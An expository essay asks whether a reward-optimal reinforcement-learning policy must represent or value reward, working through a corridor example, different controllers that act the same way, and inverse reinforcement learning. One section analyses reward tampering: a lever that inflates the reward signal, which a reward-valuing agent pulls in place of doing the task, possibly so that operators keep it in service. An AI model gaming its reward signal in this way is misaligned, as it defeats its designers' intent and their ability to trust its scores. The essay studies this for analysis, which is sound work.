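# Whether a Reward-Optimal Policy Must Represent or Value Reward

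## Optimal policies, and what it means to encode, represent or value reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes in response and the agent receives a number, called the reward. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, controllers for robots and, more recently, large language models. An agent acts optimally if it earns as much reward as its environment allows. This definition does not require the agent to contain a record of the reward, an estimate of future reward or a desire for reward. Inferring that an optimal agent must have any one of these is a separate step beyond the mathematics, and some definitions are needed to show how large each step is.

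### The formal setting

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the environment is in one of a set of states, and the agent picks one of a set of actions. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once these are given, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. The model also includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action and defines the task. The reward signal is the stream of numbers actually produced while an agent trains or acts. The signal normally matches the function, but a broken sensor or a falsified score file can make them differ, and then an agent may collect high numbers without doing the task.

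A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes, or its whole history of observations, to its actions. It may be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or it may assign probabilities to several. Since policies earn rewards over time, comparing them requires a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. That figure is the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

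$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts as 1, and the same reward one step later counts as 0.9. The value function V gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy from there. The function Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. In this field, the noun "value" means only expected return, not what anyone cares about.

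A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Richard Bellman's work of 1957.

Bellman's name is also on the equation that picks such policies out. Write V and Q for the values under an optimal policy, R(s, a) for the expected immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities. The Bellman optimality equation is then

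$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

In words, the best return available from a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted best return from wherever that action leads. There is one such equation for each state, and with γ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. A policy is optimal if, in each state, it chooses an action that attains the maximum.

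The equation can also be used to test whether a policy is optimal without comparing it with every other policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy which depends only on the current state is optimal if and only if its value function solves the equation. The "if" half follows because the optimal value function is the equation's only solution, so a policy whose value function solves the equation must have the optimal values.

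All of this assumes that the agent can see the state. In partially observable problems, several states can produce the same observation. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that there may then be no policy based on the current observation alone that is best from every state. Choosing actions at random can also work better than always choosing the same action for a given observation. In one example, three cells in a row look identical to the agent, with an exit to the right of the last cell, a penalty of 1 for every step, and the left and right controls swapped in the middle cell. An agent that starts in the first cell and always presses right moves back and forth between the first two cells forever. If it always presses left, it never leaves the first cell. Without memory, the agent does best by pressing right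 with a probability of about 0.59.

### A corridor with one reward

A simpler, fully observable corridor illustrates the definitions. It has four cells, states 1 to 4, with a goal to the right of state 4. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in state 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

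The values can be calculated backwards from state 4, where going right gives an immediate reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V(4) = 1. From state 3 the same reward comes one step later, so V(3) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Likewise, V(2) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and V(1) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. These are also the Q-values for going right. Going left gives no reward, so its Q-value is 0.9 times the value of the state where the agent ends up. Going left from either state 1 or state 2 leaves the agent in state 1, so the two Q-values are equal.

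| State | V | Q for right | Q for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The calculation assumed that going right is best, and the table confirms this. In every row, the value of "always go right" equals the larger of the two Q-values, as Bellman's equation requires. So "always go right" is optimal, and since no row contains a tie, it is the only optimal policy. "Always go left" does not satisfy the equation. An agent that follows it never reaches the goal, so its values are all 0, but in state 4 the right-hand side of the equation is 1.

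Without discounting (γ = 1), a detour would not reduce the return, so every Q-value in the table would be 1, and an agent that always chose an action with the highest Q-value might never arrive.

### Where the reward enters

An agent can learn to go right through REINFORCE, one of the older learning algorithms, which uses reward to adjust the policy. Suppose the policy consists of one adjustable number θ for each cell, and the probability p of going right from a cell is the logistic function of its θ. At the start p is 0.5 everywhere, so the agent moves left or right at random. When the agent reaches the goal, the algorithm adds α × G × (1 − p) to the cell's θ for each step right and subtracts α × G × p for each step left, where G is the return that followed the step and α is a small constant. A first successful step right from state 4 has G = 1 and so adds 0.5α. The algorithm also strengthens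 steps left on walks that reach the goal, but those steps delay the goal and so tend to have smaller returns. Over many walks, going right therefore becomes more likely.

Reward appears in this procedure only as a multiplier in the adjustment, not as an input to the policy. After training, an engineer can delete the reward function, switch off the algorithm and keep the four numbers, and the agent will still register its cell, look up θ and go right. Many training methods add a critic, a second learned function that estimates value during training, and the engineer can often discard that too. Some tasks do include reward among the policy's observations, which raises separate questions, but in the standard arrangement only the learning algorithm receives reward.

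de Font Reaulx, in slides for a talk in 2026, puts the textbook picture compactly: in a standard MDP, reward both teaches and is the target. Both descriptions fit the formalism. As teacher, reward changes the policy's parameters. As target, it supplies the yardstick by which an outside observer ranks policies. Neither role by itself puts anything about reward inside the policy, which leaves room for Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, to argue that reward shapes an agent without automatically becoming what the agent wants.

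### Four claims about one policy

If an agent always goes right in the corridor, someone might claim that its policy is optimal, that it encodes the reward, that it represents reward or return, or that it values reward. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on its behaviour in an environment. The Bellman test determines this from the policy's action in each state, the transitions and the reward function, so there is no need to inspect the agent's internals. Inspecting the agent alone would not be enough, because the same policy would be the worst one available if entering the goal gave a reward of −1.

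It follows that two machines that take the same actions everywhere are either both optimal or both not, so the definition of optimality cannot require any property on which two such machines might differ. The formalism offers little help in going further because the field has a standard model of an environment but not of an agent, a gap that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Extra premises, such as ones about the size of the environment or the range of goals an agent must handle, might still require an optimal agent to have certain internal properties, but each case needs a separate argument.

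A policy encodes X if an observer who has the whole policy could work out X from it. This can be shown by demonstrating that a different X would have gone with a different policy. "Always go right" is optimal whether entering the goal gives a reward of 1 or 100, or every step gives −1 until the agent gets out, so an observer can't tell from the policy alone which of these is the actual reward function. But an observer who already knew that exactly one end of the corridor gives reward could work out which end. Whether a policy encodes the reward function therefore depends on which reward functions the observer considers possible. Even when the observer can infer the reward function, the agent need not represent or value reward internally.

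A policy represents X if one of its internal states carries information about X and the policy uses that state to choose actions. The idea comes from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats representations as physical things whose content helps explain what a system does. He sets aside consciousness, belief and desire to focus on simpler states, such as those that keep a person balanced while walking. We can therefore apply his account to a machine without first deciding whether it believes anything.

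The definition needs both halves because part of an agent can carry information about return without the agent using it. For example, a small display attached to the corridor agent could show 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 or 1 according to the cell, but have no connection to the motors. By contrast, a machine that stores the eight Q-values from the table and goes in whichever direction has the larger entry does use them. If an experimenter changes its entry for left in state 2 to 0.95, it goes left there. This dependence is evidence of use. Finding a number inside the agent that correlates with return is much weaker evidence. Reward and return need separate checks, because in states 1 to 3 the immediate reward is 0 whatever the agent does, while the return under the optimal policy ranges from 0.729 to 0.9.

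Each cell of the corridor has a different value, so anything that registers the agent's position correlates perfectly with return. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether such a state represents position or return. Philosophers discuss the same problem in frogs, whose visual system contains a state that correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. Shea proposes, roughly, that the content comes from whichever correlation directly explains how the system manages its task. An experiment could apply this to the corridor by setting the goal's reward to 0.5 on some runs and 2 on others, with a coloured light to show which, and examining the agent's internal state in cell 3. If the state stays the same under both colours, it tracks position. If it rises and falls with the reward, and altering it can change the direction the agent takes, return is the better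 reading. Some cases will be less clear. Shea says there is no agreed answer to what fixes content, and psychologists have a similar dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or just keep track of their behaviour.

To value reward is to treat it as an end, and so to choose it over the task when the two conflict. This need not involve feelings. de Font Reaulx defines a basic value by its causal role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and his psychology can be fully explained even if holiness does not exist. Finding a return estimate inside an agent would therefore not show what the agent values. It might use the estimate to steer towards the goal without being disposed to raise the estimate by other means.

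Behaviour in the original corridor also cannot show whether an agent values reward or reaching the goal, because the only way to get reward there is to do the task. We can distinguish the two by adding a lever at the left end. Each move left in state 1 now writes a 1 into the reward signal, although the designer still wants the agent at the goal. Pulling the lever for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Even from state 4, three steps away, it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, compared with 1 for the goal. An agent that values reward and knows about the lever therefore goes left, while one that values reaching the goal goes right.

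The condition about knowledge is essential, because an agent trained before the lever existed may go right only because it doesn't know about the lever. A machine that can only output "right" will also go right, but that is no more evidence that it values the goal than that it values reward. Going left would be more informative, since it would suggest reward-seeking, that is, acting on beliefs about what earns reward. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent could seek reward as a means to something else, for instance because its operators keep high-scoring agents in service.

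## Different computations behind the same optimal behaviour

The four-cell corridor has only one optimal policy, but an engineer could build many different machines that follow it. Only some of them would contain numbers for reward or return. The five designs below are examples, each with a sensor that detects the agent's cell and a motor that moves the agent left or right.

### Five controllers for the corridor

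A lookup table has four entries, one for each cell, all set to "right". The controller reads the sensor, finds the entry for the current cell and sends it to the motor. A fixed rule is simpler because it ignores the sensor and sends "right" to the motor at every step.

A Q-maximiser stores the eight Q-values calculated earlier for the corridor. In cell 2 it looks up 0.81 for right and 0.6561 for left, and goes right because 0.81 is larger. It has no record of where the goal is or which cells are adjacent, although whoever calculated the values needed both facts.

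A reward planner stores the true reward function, the discount factor and a transition model, which lists the cell each move leads to. It doesn't store actions or Q-values. In cell 3 it uses the model to simulate routes. Two moves right reach the goal, for a return of 0.9. A move left followed by three moves right gets there two steps later, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. So it goes right, and in cell 4 it calculates again.

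The last design is also a planner, with the same transition model but no reward function. Suppose a lamp hangs over the goal. This lamp planner stores the lamp's position and looks for the shortest route to it. From cell 3, the route that starts right takes two moves and the one that starts left takes four, so the lamp planner also goes right.

These machines cannot be told apart by their moves in the original corridor. Two changes to the corridor reveal some of the differences. In the first, engineers move the goal and its reward to the left of cell 1 and leave the lamp at the right-hand end. In the second, they insert two cells before the goal, so that the goal is to the right of cell 6 and the lamp now hangs in cell 5. In both cases, they correct the planners' transition models and the reward planner's reward function, and leave the other three machines unchanged.

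| Controller | What it stores | What it computes at each step | Goal moves to the left end | Corridor gains two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Four actions | Finds the entry for its cell | Goes right, misses the goal | Gets to cell 5, which has no entry |
| Fixed rule | One action | Nothing | Goes right, misses the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Q-maximiser | Eight Q-values | Compares two numbers | Goes right, misses the goal | Gets to cell 5, which has no Q-values |
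| Reward planner | Transition model, reward function, γ | Returns of possible routes | Goes left to the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Lamp planner | Transition model, lamp's position | Lengths of routes to the lamp | Goes right to the lamp | Gets to the lamp in cell 5, short of the goal |

The reward planner did well partly because the engineers updated its reward function. With the old one, it would also have moved right. Its advantage is that one correction to the reward function redirects it in every cell, whereas the lookup table needs four new entries and the Q-maximiser needs eight new numbers.

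By the definition of representation given earlier, the lookup table and the fixed rule represent neither reward nor return. The Q-maximiser represents return, and the reward planner represents both. The lamp planner has a world model, plans ahead and pursues a target, but it represents neither reward nor return. Many other targets at the right-hand end would have worked as well as the lamp. A controller's sophistication is therefore weak evidence about whether it tracks reward.

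Even the reward planner need not value reward. Suppose the engineers install the lever from the earlier example, which writes a 1 into the reward signal at each pull. The planner scores routes with a stored function that gives 1 for the goal and nothing for the lever, so it still heads for the goal, even if its transition model includes the lever. To make it head for the lever instead, the engineers would have to replace that function with a prediction of the reward signal.

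### Marr's levels and Block's table

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The level of implementation covers the physical parts. A shop till and a child with a pencil both add, but they represent numbers differently, follow different steps and are made of different materials. Calling a controller optimal describes it at the computational level. The five controllers compute the same function from cells to moves but use different algorithms.

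A larger table can match the reward planner even when the corridor's length and goal position vary. Lengths from 1 to 10, with the goal at either end, give 20 corridors with 110 cells in total. If the sensor also reports the length and which end has the goal, a table with 110 entries can match the planner in every corridor, again without a transition model or a reward function. This answers a possible objection that the controllers never really behaved alike, because some of them acted differently in the altered corridors. The objection counts what a system would do in other circumstances as part of its behaviour, and holds that systems that match in all circumstances must also match inside.

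Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a similar case for conversation. Because people can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, Block imagines programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's next sentence. After each reply, it repeats this with the strings that match the whole exchange so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the interrogator might type, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that intelligence is therefore more than the capacity to respond sensibly, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

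He claims only that at least one kind of processing, searching through stored conversations, does not amount to intelligence, however good the results. He accepts that Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from those of humans could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, holds that his argument is unsound because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

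That dispute matters much less for reward, because representing return, as defined earlier, requires a particular kind of internal state, whereas intelligence is an everyday concept on which intuitions differ. The 110-entry table has no such state, whatever one thinks of Block's machine. Motives raise a further difficulty because ordinary descriptions of behaviour often assume a cause. Block points out elsewhere that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what is in the person's mind. Likewise, anyone who describes the walk down the corridor as "seeking the reward" is already making a claim about the controller.

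### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

The main reply to cases like Block's is to ask where the table came from. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that "agent-like architecture" could mean a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

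Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent might be to search for it with something that has an agent's architecture. He did not accept a program that prints every possible table either. One of those tables would behave like an agent, but finding it might again take an agent. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

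Block's example fits this well. He credits all the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers, who had to use imagination and judgment to decide which conversations were sensible. He and Garrabrant are largely answering different questions, since Block asks about the machine itself and Garrabrant allows an answer that refers to the machine's history.

Garrabrant considered his question poorly specified and said the trick would be to define its terms so that the answer was both true and useful. If any information about outcomes counts as a world model, and any process that supplies such information counts as search, the implication holds almost trivially. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, looked for a result about the system itself. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely has an internal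 world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as, for example, the model gets larger.

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, also settled for a claim about probability. Its *Agent structure problem* conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes this in more detail as a filter that removes from some class of systems those that don't behave like agents. The conjecture is that most of the remaining systems have an agent's structure. Lookup tables among them would refute it only if they were common.

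Limiting the size of controllers can exclude lookup tables. A table covering every corridor up to length 10 needs 110 entries, and one covering every corridor up to length 1,000 needs 1,001,000. The reward planner's program stays the same length but takes longer to run. If the class contains only controllers too small to hold a million entries, it excludes the complete table for corridors up to length 1,000. Block's table for an hour's conversation is also finite, but far too large for anyone to store.

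In the corridors, a controller that always moves towards the end with the goal needs only one comparison and almost no memory. It acts optimally in corridors of every length without a transition model, a search or a return estimate. A limit on policy size therefore rules out memorisation here but does not make planning necessary. Proofs about policy size can establish more in environments where no such shortcut exists, but Dovetail admits that its version is not yet a theorem or even a precise conjecture, because the group is still working out which objects the idea is true of.

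The answer matters in practice to Dovetail because, if the conjecture is mostly true, an observer can bound how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems may perform reliably across many environments without having the internal structure of an agent, and the group expects those systems to be less dangerous.

### Reward in the training process

Even if Garrabrant's longer conjecture is true, reward could still be absent from the policy. Suppose a tester writes out all 16 tables that assign left or right to each of the four cells, runs each table from every cell and keeps the one with the highest returns. This is the lookup table described above. The tester recorded the returns and used them to choose the table, but the table itself contains only four actions.

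Training with REINFORCE can have the same result, since the finished policy contains the four adjusted numbers but not the returns used to adjust them. Explaining why the agent goes right requires mentioning reward, but the reward may appear only in the agent's history.

If the engineers switch learning off and then install the lever, the four numbers stay the same. If they leave learning on, an agent that still goes left now and then will sometimes pull the lever, collect a higher return and become more likely to go left again. The agent and the learning algorithm together respond to the reward signal, even if the agent alone does not.

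Proving that the policy contains an agent-like structure would not show whether it represents or values reward either. Dovetail's *Defining agents* says that agents have world models and values (in the everyday sense of things they care about), and that detecting an agent would therefore probably involve finding where it represents them. The lamp planner would pass this test, because it has a world model and aims for the lamp. Training might equally well have produced the Q-maximiser or the reward planner, which do represent return, so whether and where reward is represented depends on the particular policy.

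### Trained networks with the same outputs

An engineer chose the internals of the five controllers, whereas training determines the internals of a neural network. A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and the strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. Training usually works by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The clearest comparisons of networks with matching outputs come from tasks without reward, so they can show that training leads to different internals behind the same answers, but not whether a given policy represents reward.

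Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. One was a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose attention mechanism can multiply parts of the input together. In the other, they fixed the attention at a constant so that it could not perform this multiplication. After training, both networks had arranged the numbers around circles.

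From there, the researchers argued, the two networks proceeded differently, as an ordinary 12-hour clock can illustrate. The standard network appeared to add angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° past the top, so the answer is 1. Zhong and colleagues called this the "clock" algorithm, and it requires multiplication. The other network took the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre. For example, 0 + 2 and 5 + 9 both come to 2, and both midpoints fall on the line that joins 1 and 7. The network therefore only has to identify the line, and it can do this with absolute values. The algorithm is called "pizza" because the line cuts through two opposite slices of the circle.

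The pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Its accuracy was 91.4% when the researchers kept three circles and 32.8% when they kept only one.

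The pizza method can also be detected from the scores a network gives to possible answers, because the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. After isolating single circles, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Both complete networks chose the right answer every time, which is what counts for a policy, but their scores differed.

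Two analyses from 2025 dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together identify it. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two programs that run the same search method with different data structures. In Marr's terms, the disagreement is about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

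Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock does not arise in practice. They examined whole groups of neurons across hundreds of networks, and also reanalysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, the activity of a group of first-layer neurons formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, the neurons formed a torus, a doughnut-like surface that here takes four dimensions to describe. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and put both in one family, but the two shapes preserve different information, since 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 land on the same point of the disc and on different points of the torus.

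Modular addition is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023 that networks solve the same task with unrelated algorithms. But if networks do converge on one method, the reason is how they train. Getting the right answers would not by itself require that method, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves describe the clock algorithm as theoretically plausible.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows a starker contrast in networks that generate images. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every input. The researchers took a network that draws a skull, reset its weights at random and trained it with SGD to reproduce the picture. The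 retrained network's skull looks the same as the original. Each neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture too.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the two sides become symmetric only at the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye, but in the SGD network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD pattern a "fractured entangled representation" because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and things that should vary separately interfere with each other. The disorder remained when they analysed the network along different axes. However, the networks are tiny, people guided the breeding, and the researchers do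 not claim that SGD always has this effect.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when such networks are trained further. In one experiment, they built a network by hand that computes both arms of the V-shaped function y = |x| with a shared mechanism, and trained other networks with SGD to fit the same curve. They then retrained each network on the right arm alone, lowering its slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again, for 20 rounds. The hand-built network kept the left arm largely intact, while the SGD networks lost it much faster.

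The bred pictures gave a similar result. When Lehman and Stanley retrained part of the skull so that its mouth opened and closed, the bred network preserved the rest of the face through 30 cycles, while the SGD network's picture steadily degraded. They had generated the open mouth by changing a weight in the bred network, which might have given that network an unfair advantage. The advantage remained when they made new targets in an image-editing program, though some targets worked better than others. It disappeared when they painted an X on one side of the skull, a change that fits neither network's internal organisation. Similarly, the fixed rule in the corridor still works when there are two extra cells but fails when the goal moves to the other end.

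## What an optimal policy reveals about the reward function

Machines that act alike can differ inside, so it is useful to ask how much an observer could learn from the policy alone. Suppose the observer knows what the agent does in every state, how the environment responds, how steeply the agent discounts future reward, and that the policy is optimal. Inferring the reward function from this information is called inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a reward function but can watch an expert, such as a driver. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function.

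### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

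Here R lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π contains those under the policy. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's value function. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to at least as much value as any other action. This is the Bellman test with the policy fixed and the rewards unknown, and infinitely many reward functions usually satisfy it.

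Rewards in the corridor can also depend on the move, so there are eight of them (one for each direction in each cell) but only four inequalities. The observer can assign any rewards to the four moves right, even −100 each. Those rewards determine the value of always going right, and the policy is optimal as long as the rewards for moving left are low enough. The agent's behaviour therefore puts no limit on the rewards for moving right.

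A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't either if the steps go on forever, but in the corridor they stop at the goal. A bonus of 1 per step would make wandering worth 10 and entering the goal worth 2, so the agent would avoid the goal.

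### A prize or a set of penalties

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described another family of changes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, now known as potential shaping. It starts with any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. The reward for a move from s to s′ then becomes

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The additions cancel along the way. Entering a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the potential, discounted by the same factor γ. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, which the agent's actions can't change. Every return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. Φ must be 0 at the goal because no later move would cancel it.

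Taking the corridor's value function as the potential gives these rewards:

| Cell | New reward for right | New reward for left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

If the prize is removed, every step right gives a reward of 0, including the step into the goal, and every step left gives a negative reward. The optimal value is then 0 in every cell. An agent that seeks the prize and an agent that avoids the penalties both always go right, so the policy does not reveal whether the reward function includes a prize or only penalties. If each agent stored its Q-values, those values would differ.

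Watching the agents learn might not help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards whose initial Q-values include the potential. In the corridor, a penalty learner that starts with Q-values of 0 could match a prize learner that starts with optimistic ones.

### What other evidence would add

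Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classified these ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of evidence, they worked out which changes to the reward function would leave the evidence unchanged, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
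| A noisy policy, with a known level of noise | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes of an action |
| The optimal Q-values | Redistribution between outcomes of an action |
| The return of every possible complete route | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |

The reward function is most ambiguous when inferred from an optimal policy. To construct another reward function with the same optimal policy, an observer can choose any function of the state as the new value function, give the optimal actions exactly the rewards that produce those values, and give every other action a reward too low to make it optimal. Potential shaping is a special case of this construction.

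A noisy agent reveals more about its reward function than an optimal one because it makes worse mistakes less often. In one standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's Q-value minus the state's value and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β at 10 and a prize of 1, the agent goes right from cell 3 about 85% of the time. With a prize of 2, it does so about 97% of the time, so an observer who knows β can tell the two prizes apart. But the penalty agent loses 0.171 by stepping left from cell 3, the same as an agent with a prize of 1, so those two agents make mistakes equally often.

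When an action has several possible outcomes, reward can be redistributed among them without changing the optimal policy, because the policy depends only on their average reward. For example, if a step sometimes slips, the reward for slipping can go up and the reward for succeeding can go down so that the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the observer only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, because any reward function that fits the policy will do, apart from degenerate ones such as zero everywhere. It can matter a great deal in a changed environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution alone can give the inferred reward any expected value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For example, if engineers open a door from cell 1 straight to the goal, the agent's earlier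 behavior doesn't show how much reward it would get for going through.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Observing the agent after the change as well solves this problem. Suppose the prize is for entering the goal, while each penalty is for pressing the left control in a particular cell, wherever that leads. Engineers then swap the controls. Once the prize agent has adapted, it presses left and still reaches the goal. The penalty agent keeps pressing right, which incurs no penalty, and ends up staying in cell 1.

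Amin and Singh show the most this approach can reveal about rewards that depend only on the state. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which no number of experiments can remove, covers scale, added constants and the zero reward, which is consistent with any behavior. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test enough choices, and an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can remove it.

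An optimal agent's choices in a series of gambles can reveal a state's relative reward. Suppose rewards are rescaled so that the best state gives a reward of 1 per step and the worst gives 0. In some third state, the agent can either stay forever or enter a lottery that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p or to the worst with probability 1 − p. An optimal agent stays if the state's reward is above p and gambles if it is below. Setting p at the midpoint of the range of possible rewards halves that range, so ten gambles narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

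Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with just two environments, but for an agent that also earns a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its actions random. In a single environment, any function v can be the agent's value function, and each choice of v goes with exactly one reward function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The corridor has eight rewards, but the policy supplies only four independent probabilities, one per cell, which leaves four free numbers, the values of the cells. Each action probability depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. A second environment with different transitions or a different discount factor changes how much the next step is worth but not the immediate reward. If the two environments differ enough, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, but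 if they barely differ, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also considers several experts with the same reward, likewise finds a degree of freedom that no observation of their policies can remove.

These results depend on which variables the observer assumes can affect the reward. Amin and Singh allow only the state, and Cao and colleagues allow the state and action. If the next state can also affect the reward, the penalties could be for moving from one cell to another, regardless of which control the agent pressed. The observer then could not tell the two agents apart by swapping the controls, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under all transition probabilities.

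### Planner and reward

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the agent maximises its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because they study human preferences, and humans do not plan perfectly. They treat an agent as a pair of a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

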